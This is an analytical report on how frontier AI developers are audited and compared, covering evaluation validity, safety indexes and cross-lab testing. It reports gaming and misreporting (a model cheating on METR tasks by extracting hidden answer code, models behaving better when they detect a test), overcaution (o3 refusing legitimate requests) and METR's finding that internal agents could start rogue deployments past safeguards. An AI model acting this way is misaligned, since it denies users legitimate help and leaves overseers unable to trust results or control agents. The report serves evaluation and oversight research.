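| Liability for negligence | Poor work can cost the auditor money | Payment comes after the harm, and courts need a standard of care | Germany's law after Wirecard |

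Koivula and Tlaie have proposed the most detailed version of pooled fees. Each leading company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels, into a fund run by an independent non-profit. The non-profit would both choose and pay the assessors. Developers that rent much of their computing power could pay much less than rivals that build their own data centres, because rent may not count as capital spending. A charge based on the computing power each company uses would be fairer. Koivula and Tlaie also propose that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money. Because the Forum belongs to the developers, they should have no say in which assessor evaluates which company.

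Choosing the assessor is probably the most important power to take away from developers. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers choose from a list of licensed auditors. This would keep out incompetent auditors, but a developer could still choose the most lenient one on the list. With so few qualified groups, a purely random draw could assign a team without biologists to a biology claim. A regulator could instead draw from the groups that have the right skills and no conflict of interest. The developer could object on security grounds, but would have to give its reasons in writing.

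Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods both for developers' staff who become auditors and for auditors who join developers. The length matters more in AI than in accounting, because somebody who waits two years after leaving a developer may know little about how it now trains its models. Barring new auditors only from examining their former employer would waste less knowledge than keeping them out of all audits. Koivula and Tlaie also recommend rotating assessors after a set period. Gujarat's three-year limit is a reason not to expect much from rotation alone, since an auditor who loses one client still has to please the next.

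Re-audits would have to be more frequent in AI than in Gujarat. If an auditor files 15 reports a year and a random fifth of all reports are rechecked, the chance that at least one of the 15 is rechecked is about 96%. For an auditor with two clients, the chance would be only 36%. It would make more sense to recheck part of every AI audit, starting with results that a second team can reproduce on a stored model. The second team could also confirm that repairs work.

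For audits that can't be checked against a second measurement, Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could have a few false entries added to a copy of a developer's monitoring records and see whether the auditor notices. This would test the auditor's diligence without requiring agreement on how dangerous the model is.

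Liability is the weakest of the five for catastrophic risks. Penalties for failed financial audits have sometimes been tiny. FTX's accountants were fined $745,000, according to Scholl, and a German regulator fined EY €500,000 over Wirecard, though it also barred the firm from some new audits for two years. Much larger penalties would deter carelessness, but no audit firm could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a single lawsuit could ruin a non-profit that had done careful work. Until there are standards for judging a model's overall risk, liability is better suited to failures that a court can recognise, such as an auditor claiming to have read records it never opened or hiding that it owns shares in the client.

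## Whether evaluations can support the claims

Even an auditor whom no developer chose or paid would depend on the available tests, and a test result can be accurate without supporting the safety claim based on it. For example, if a model fails all ten attempts to break into a practice network, that result supports the claim that it can't break into networks only if the testers gave it enough time and tools, the network resembled real ones, the model was trying, and customers will get the same model. Researchers use the term "validity" for whether a result justifies the conclusion drawn from it.

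Poor validity extends beyond a few careless tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings. Its recommendations include working out what benchmarks can't measure.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts. Too little effort makes the model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

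The number of tokens (words or fragments of words) a model can use on each task can greatly affect its results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' time horizon on AISI's hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI sets this horizon at 80% success instead of METR's usual 50%, so its figures aren't comparable with METR's.

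A low token limit cuts off the hardest tasks first, because tasks that take people longer usually take models more tokens. Models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only with at least 10 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million. These long tasks matter most to a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model's score is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats the score as a lower bound. Newer models also gain more from larger budgets, so a fixed limit may hide more of each new generation's ability. But on a benchmark of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

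An attacker needs money but little skill to raise the token budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another AISI study, reports gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which required no special expertise from the operator.

AISI still uses the 2.5 million limit to track progress, because without it the best models succeed so often that nobody can calculate a horizon. A setting can therefore be the best one for comparing two models and still be poor for judging whether either is safe.

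Testers also need time. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before release, while a voluntary standard for evaluators says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a claim about a model's capabilities that omits how testers elicited them as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

### Tests unlike real use

AISI's practice networks have no active defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI therefore concluded only that this Anthropic model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The lack of realistic defenses may make the model look more dangerous than it is.

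Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, but nobody could have predicted from that score that it would do much worse on curl, a heavily audited code library. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the model found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl was an unusually hard target, since its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it, and finding a flaw is a different skill from exploiting one.

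Evidence from real use can also be hard to interpret. In May 2026, soon after Mythos Preview appeared, reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 baseline. Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to find such vulnerabilities, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more searching.

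### Leaked and faulty questions

A model can score well on a benchmark without the ability it is supposed to measure if the answers have leaked into its training data. A leak makes the model look more dangerous than it is on a hacking test, but safer than it is on a test of refusals. In the second case, the model may have learned to refuse only the requests in the test.

Some leaks have little effect on scores. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information online. Anthropic revised its results for Claude Opus 4.6 on this benchmark after an improved check flagged 11 answers that one version of the system had reached by unintended routes. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

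Faulty questions can distort a score much more. ExploitGym gives models 898 real software flaws and asks them to use each one to run code of their choice. Its creators told Epoch AI that only an estimated 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this. A model that scores 60% may therefore be close to the maximum, though a reader would naturally assume it had failed four solvable problems in ten. Epoch treats 65% as a perfect score. It also thinks that tests with scores near the maximum were one reason people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model.

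### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often distinguish a test from real use, even when it doesn't say so. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to that awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common.

Later models have the same problem. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5's rates of test awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". It also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test significantly more often than Anthropic's earlier models did. Mowshowitz agrees with the company that awareness had not yet distorted the results for Opus 4.6 very much. He expects later Opus models to recognise tests better and mention it less. A developer that counted only the mentions would then report an improvement while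 the problem got worse.

Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't detect that it is being tested, and never when it does. If it detects four tests out of five, testers will measure a rate of 1%, one fifth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make testers more confident in the 1% figure without correcting it.

### A tested version that differs from the one in use

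Developers often keep training a model after outsiders have begun to test it, and some people who disagreed about Mythos Preview were talking about different versions of it. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and had never finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version with the same name had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Epoch AI found that an early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the one Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger.

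Safety scores can also depend on the software around a model. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark that follows new legislation on AI risks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores of 1.00 entirely because filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Models whose own behaviour was scored ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The perfect scores are good evidence about the service that most customers use, but no evidence about what either model would do for a thief who had copied its weights or a customer whose access didn't include the filters.

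Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For *AIR-BENCH Live*, one condition would be that the filter stays on. A common reporting format could require developers to give such details, along with the exact version and the token budget.

### How scoring rules change the result

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks, and the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup (METR, 2026). In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon differed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

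| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Work the model completes within the rules |
| Not at all; it discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Work on what remains, with no data for several of the long tasks |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable | Tasks on which the model gets a passing mark by any means |

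The rule also changes the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos at 11.3 hours. At 270 hours, it would have been far ahead of both.

The best rule depends on the claim. A business that wants to know how much honest work it can delegate should look at the lowest figure. Someone worried about what a model might achieve by breaking rules has a reason to look at the highest, though exploiting a bug in a test is much easier than doing seven weeks of work. Discarding the attempts removes some of the most informative tasks and leaves an interval too wide to be useful.

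METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on OpenAI's own results and on progress continuing much as before, which is weaker support than an independent measurement would have given.

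Some scoring rules reward a model that shows no judgement at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads 571 records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

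F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Averaging a model's accuracy on safe records with its accuracy on unsafe records avoids this problem, because the program would then score 0.5, the same as random guessing.

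### How much "no failures found" proves

Suppose a developer sends its model 30 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If an evaluation finds no failures in 30 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5%. For 300 trials it is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this bound. Two developers could therefore both truthfully report "no failures found" when the bound for one was ten times as high as for the other.

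Even the stronger claim allows a lot of harm. At a failure rate of 1%, a service that received 100,000 harmful requests would comply with about 1,000 of them. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and representative. Three hundred rewordings of one request are not independent, since a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest, so they may provide little more evidence than a single trial. Trials are representative if they resemble the requests the model will face. An adaptive attacker breaks this assumption by studying each refusal, changing the approach, and reusing whatever works.

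Wang and colleagues' results show how misleading the bound can be. They put forbidden requests to 22 models using a well-known role-play jailbreak, and 11 refused every time. With 50 requests, the formula gives each of those 11 an upper bound of about 6%. But when Wang and colleagues averaged the results over three published jailbreaks, no model had a perfect score. The bound applied only to the first jailbreak, and a real attacker could have tried another.

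An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed, even without adapting the attack. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%.

### Six successes in ten against three in ten

In AISI's May 2026 results, the newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Ten runs each are too few to show that one developer's model is twice as good as the other's at attacking networks.

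Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a gap at least this large would arise by chance if the two models were equally able. Between them, the models succeeded in nine of 20 runs. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine runs out of 20, and in 62,120 of them one model gets at least six of the nine successes. The two-sided p-value is therefore 62,120 ÷ 167,960, or about 0.37.

The results are compatible with a large difference between the models or none, because the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and from about 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5. If AISI had run each model 30 times and got the same proportions, the p-value would have been about 0.04, which would have been much stronger evidence of a real difference.

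The older version of Mythos Preview also scored 3 out of 10 and the newer one 6, so on this network alone the improvement could be luck. Other evidence makes a real difference more likely in both comparisons. The newer version finished Cooling Tower three times, and no other model had finished it. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and put the version that Anthropic's partners received about seven months ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. AISI warns against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability.

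### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

A higher score on a safety benchmark may mean only that the developer has built a more capable model. To test for this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the results of a few dozen models on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's results into a single capability score, using a statistical method to find the combination that best captured the differences between models. They then measured the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the models' capability scores and their results on various safety benchmarks.

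Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. The correlation was 0.82 for a test of everyday moral knowledge and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could raise either score by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". The score may still be accurate, since more capable models may well be more truthful, but it isn't evidence that the developer did anything specifically to make the model safer.

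The other benchmarks gave different results. Resistance to jailbreaks had a weak negative correlation with capability. More capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they knew much more that could help someone build a weapon. The scoring rule also mattered, as two ways of measuring whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy had correlations of 0.96 and 0.20 with accuracy on the same questions. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that measured nothing would also have a low correlation.

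Later studies support the view that capability and safe behaviour are largely separate, though the details are less certain. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose dangerous actions, the correlation between general capability and safety was only about 0.10. Wang and colleagues found that more knowledgeable models were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and good behaviour was −0.44 across 21 models, but shrank to −0.16 when they expanded the group to 40.

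Wang and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks often give conflicting results. Of 18 models, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B did best at avoiding harmful tasks on one benchmark and worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. The harmful-task benchmark counts a failed attempt as safe, so the model's incompetence may have raised its score. Results are more consistent between benchmarks that measure similar things. After adjusting for the models' knowledge, the harmful-task scores had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, although the uncertainty was wide.

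Comparing only a few models can also produce misleading patterns. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models. A comparison of frontier developers would usually include fewer than ten companies, so a striking pattern among them could easily result from which models the testers happened to choose.

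### Which claims tests support best

Tests are best at showing that something is possible. If a model takes over a practice network without a leaked answer, or a jailbreak gets past a safeguard, the result holds even if elicitation was weak. Tests can also give decent support to a claim that a safeguard stops a particular kind of attack, if the developer describes the attacks and reports how many trials it ran.

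Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability are harder to support, and more so as models improve. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones with 10 million tokens, so testers could be fairly confident that it was far from finishing. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 with the same budget. To show that a model which gets that far can't finish, testers need much larger budgets and evidence that its score has stopped rising. AISI is trying to work out how large a budget has to be before a failure is informative.

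Tests give the least support to claims that a model has no aims its developer would forbid, since a model that hid such aims well could get the same score. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't game their tasks to pursue very long-term goals. But Mallen also said it is very difficult to ensure that results generalize beyond the settings in which researchers tested a model.

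GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. This is awkward for developers, because a model that had really become safer would also misbehave less. METR says that nobody can distinguish these two cases with the usual pre-release tests, and that doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. Training records could help, like those OpenAI has agreed to show Apollo.

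## What existing comparisons of developers measure

A customer or legislator who wants to know which frontier developer is most careful can already consult several rankings. Most of them compare the documents that companies publish, and some compare how models respond to the same questions. In early 2026 METR examined private evidence from four developers at once, but it chose not to rank them.

### Three indexes of policy and disclosure

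The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about. The institute converted the letters to numbers, averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, and then averaged the six area scores.

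Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (a C+) on a scale where an A is 4.0. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for existential safety, which covers plans to control systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company got more than a D+ in that category. The reviewers found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and that none had run controlled trials to measure how much its flagship model helped people cause harm.

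The reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator. This let them give little credit for a well-written policy that a company ignored, but it also made the grading less consistent. The institute added an indicator on military use this year and described most of the companies as pursuing defence work, but the reviewers explicitly counted it against only Anthropic. Small differences in grade also mean little. The index lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text, though a C+ is worth 2.3. If one reviewer had given OpenAI a B instead of a C in one area, its overall score would have risen to at least 2.3.

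SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% on one it covers moderately well, and 100% on one where nobody could reasonably ask for more. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Two researchers did the first scoring, two more checked it, and SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores.

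Anthropic came first again, with 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped write its framework. SaferAI disclosed this, and the score may be fair, but an auditor in the same position would have a conflict of interest. The ratings cover Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which still contained the pledge to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

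The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures whether companies disclose information about their models. A company could therefore score high by openly describing a dangerous model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average score was just under 41. Twelve indicators cover how a company acquired its training data, ten cover the model's risks and the measures taken against them, and others cover matters such as water use and the model's cost. IBM, which is not a frontier developer, scored 95, the highest in the index's history.

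### Where the rankings agree

Five frontier developers appear in all three indexes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) dates from July 2025, close enough to the other two for a fair comparison. Most of the Stanford scores below come from Wan and colleagues' ranking of the companies. The exact figure for xAI is from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and Meta's is from Stanford HAI, the institute for human-centred AI. The ranks in brackets are among these five companies only.

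| Developer | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | SaferAI, December 2025 | Stanford, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (1st) | 34% (1st) | 1st or 2nd | 2.66 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) | 3rd | 2.28 (2nd) |
| Google DeepMind (Google at Stanford) | 1.76 (3rd) | 20% (4th) | 1st or 2nd | 2.01 (3rd) |
| Meta | 1.06 (5th) | 21% (3rd) | 31 (4th) | 1.32 (4th) |
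| xAI | 1.23 (4th) | 16% (5th) | 14 (5th) | 0.65 (5th) |

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI agreed on the order of eight of the ten possible pairs among five companies. Chance could explain this agreement, since two random rankings of five companies would match at least this closely about 12% of the time. The indexes also draw on many of the same public documents, so a company that writes well about safety can score well in all of them.

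The comparisons differ most clearly on Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because its framework contained explicit threat scenarios and more detailed promises to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other indexes also count research and system cards, which raises Google DeepMind's score. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

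SaferAI's choice of weights also affects the ranking. Google DeepMind leads Meta by 27% to 20% on treating risks, and Meta leads in the other three groups. If the treatment of risks counted for 40% of the total and each other group for 20%, Google DeepMind would be ahead by 21.6% to 21.0%. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is just as sensitive to the weights. Without the governance criteria, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 29%. OpenAI's lead over Meta and Google DeepMind is much more reliable because it beats both in all four groups, so no weighting of the groups could put either above it.

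Criteria and weights may not explain every difference between rankings. For its 2026 section on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators but its own reviewers, who gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. SaferAI had ranked Meta higher. Both companies had revised their frameworks since SaferAI rated them, so the change in order could be due to the reviewers or the revisions.

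The disagreement over Meta and xAI has since disappeared. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's full ranking and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers credited Meta with more evaluations and better threat modelling. They gave xAI a failing grade on current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children. But some of xAI's fall may reflect a change in what the institute measured, because xAI had for the first time declined to answer the survey and the institute had added an indicator on safety incidents.

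### Whether scorecards reward paperwork

The usual objection to these indexes is that a company can improve its score by writing better documents without making its models safer. SaferAI's ratings are the most open to this objection. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company would score 51%, well above Anthropic, if it adopted the best provision any rival had written for each criterion, which it could do before testing any models.

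A company can also break the commitments in its framework. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a document much like a system card). An early draft of the framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version in August 2025. Under SaferAI's method, xAI gets a low score because the final text is vague, but the method can't penalise it for breaking the promises it did make.

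Ratings can also underrate a careful company that publishes little. Google DeepMind objected that SaferAI's July 2025 ratings did not take all of the company's safety efforts into account, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

Stelling and colleagues accept that their scores may overrate some companies and underrate others, and that nobody can tell which without independent audits. They argue that a sparse framework is still a fault, because the criteria cover practices companies ought to document publicly. Firm promises also carry legal risk, since California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so SaferAI scores "we will" higher than "we may consider".

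The reply works better for low scores than for high ones. A low score shows that the company has promised the public little it could be held to, whatever its staff do in private, while a high score shows only that its promises are detailed. An audit against a company's own policy has a similar weakness, but SaferAI applies the same criteria to every company and would give Birch a low score for its undemanding policy.

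The Future of Life Institute partly avoids the problem by looking at companies' conduct. Its reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but lowered the company's score for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops former staff from criticising it. Such evidence depends on what journalists and courts uncover, so a company with more users and press attention will probably have more recorded incidents. The institute must also assume that companies' official reports are truthful. Some of its indicators have little to do with safe conduct, such as whether a company answered the institute's own survey or endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

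eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use. A hospital choosing between two models would learn little from the fact that one developer has a better whistleblowing policy, though a legislator deciding which companies need supervision might learn quite a lot.

### Whether companies changed in response

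The best evidence that a scorecard had an effect comes from Stanford. Six months after the first edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored companies on the same 100 indicators, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of searching for public information themselves, as they had for the first. According to Wan and colleagues, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and some set up internal processes to do so.

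The companies responded with information that had not been public before. Some of it was easy to provide, such as statements that a company used no human labour to create its training data. But several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their flagship models.

In 2025 the average score fell back to just under 41, and Meta's fell from 60 to 31. The researchers had changed the indicators and tightened the standard for what counted as disclosure, but these changes explain only part of the fall. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its total score was among the highest.

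How much effort a company puts into an index also affects its score. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition, while the researchers wrote the reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher on average. More open companies may be more willing to write a report, though, and Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI without writing one. Still, anyone comparing two scores should know whether each company wrote its own report.

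There is less evidence that SaferAI's ratings changed behaviour. Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in October 2024, and Meta overtook it in July 2025. Stelling and colleagues say the first edition counted research papers and system cards as well as frameworks, while the second counted only frameworks, though Semafor describes the two as the same analysis. That change would tend to lower the score of a company with a lot of published research. Meta had also promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework, so it had a reason to write one regardless of the ratings.

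The Future of Life Institute's grades did not stop Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from loosening or dropping earlier commitments to pause. At least in Anthropic's case, fear of falling behind competitors mattered more than the prospect of a lower grade. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid the bottom of a ranking but gain little from reaching the top. The five Frontier Model Forum members in their index all scored in the middle. If they are right, an index can shame the worst companies into publishing something but will do much less to improve the leaders.

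### Shared tests of model behaviour

Shared benchmarks are a useful complement to the indexes because well-written policies can't raise a model's score on them. HELM Safety, which Stanford launched in November 2024, measures models on qualities such as fairness and resistance to harmful behaviour. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, launched AILuminate a month later. This benchmark gives a chatbot prompts about a dozen kinds of hazard and grades its answers from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers can't train on them.

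Both tests use the same questions for every model, and nobody has to take the developer's word for the results. But they mainly measure how a chatbot responds to harmful or sensitive requests. Neither would show whether a model can attack a defended network, whether its developer monitors it inside the company, or whether staff follow the safety framework. Scores may also reflect the model's general capability or a filter outside the model.

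The Future of Life Institute includes four sets of benchmark results, one of them from HELM Safety, in its grades for current harms. Reviewers found Alibaba's results stronger than expected, and OpenAI's were among the best. But they also considered lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's products had contributed to suicide and self-harm, and one reviewer described passing the benchmarks as "basic functionality". OpenAI received a C in this area and Alibaba a C-. Benchmark scores and conduct can diverge widely. For example, a model can refuse nearly every harmful request in a short test and still harm a vulnerable person over months of conversation.

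### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) called it the first exercise of its kind, and both companies published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves, helped people do harm, or could undermine safety evaluations and human oversight. OpenAI tested Anthropic's models for jailbreaks, invented facts and scheming, and checked whether they followed the instruction hierarchy, the rules on whose instructions take priority.

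Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with harmful requests than it had expected. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* reports that OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, was the least open to misuse but also refused too many legitimate requests. Anthropic's Claude models generally did well on the instruction hierarchy tests. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that they often declined to answer in the tests for invented facts. VentureBeat adds that they succeeded more often than OpenAI's models at subtle sabotage in a simulated setting. Their higher success rate may reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness to sabotage.

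These findings can't support a ranking, and the companies did not intend one. Each company used its own tests, perhaps developed while working on its own models, which could have given those models an advantage. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, so the results don't describe the products that customers used. Anthropic left out OpenAI's o3-pro because its testing tools did not work well with that model. OpenAI tested Claude with reasoning on by default.

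OpenAI's automated scorer may also have unfairly penalised Claude's more nuanced refusals and favoured blunt ones, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. In the tests for invented facts, it is harder to decide how to weigh wrong answers against correct ones. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions, 24 correctly and six wrongly, while another answers 90, 63 correctly and 27 wrongly. A lawyer might prefer the first model because it makes far fewer errors, while a student might prefer the second because it gives more correct answers.

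Still, a rival has the expertise to run difficult tests and little reason to be lenient. But it also controls access to its own models. Earlier that August, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools over an alleged breach of its terms of service, Engadget reports. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time the results appeared, so part of the comparison was out of date. Anthropic said it expected such joint work to be only a small part of its safety evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*.

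### What METR gave up for access

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, came closest to a comparison based on private evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part under the same procedure between 16 February and 16 March. They gave METR access to their best internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and information on how fast the models were improving. METR therefore had similar kinds of evidence from all four for the same month, which none of the public indexes has.

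METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means (the harmful actions they were able to take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could get past the safeguards). METR drew on its own tests, information from the companies, published system cards and the results of an embedded red-teaming exercise at Anthropic.

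METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They could not have made one highly robust, so a serious effort by the company to find and stop it would probably have worked. METR expected rogue deployments to become harder to find and stop within months, and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

The conclusion is about the four companies as a group, so a customer of one company could not tell from it alone whether that company monitored its agents as well as the others did. METR says it tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". It also let companies redact or anonymise non-public information, and noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

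A company could also leave without the public knowing it had taken part, at any point before it approved the use of its private information. METR wrote a private report for each company first, so a company could have withdrawn after reading an unfavourable one. There is no public evidence that any company did this, but the possibility makes the list of participants hard to interpret. For example, xAI may be absent because METR didn't invite it, because it refused or because it left.

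METR accepted these terms in exchange for access. It says that its work relies on strong working relationships with the companies and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons to, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful evaluator might leave out such claims, but one that depends on the company's goodwill has less reason to apply the same standard to flattering claims.

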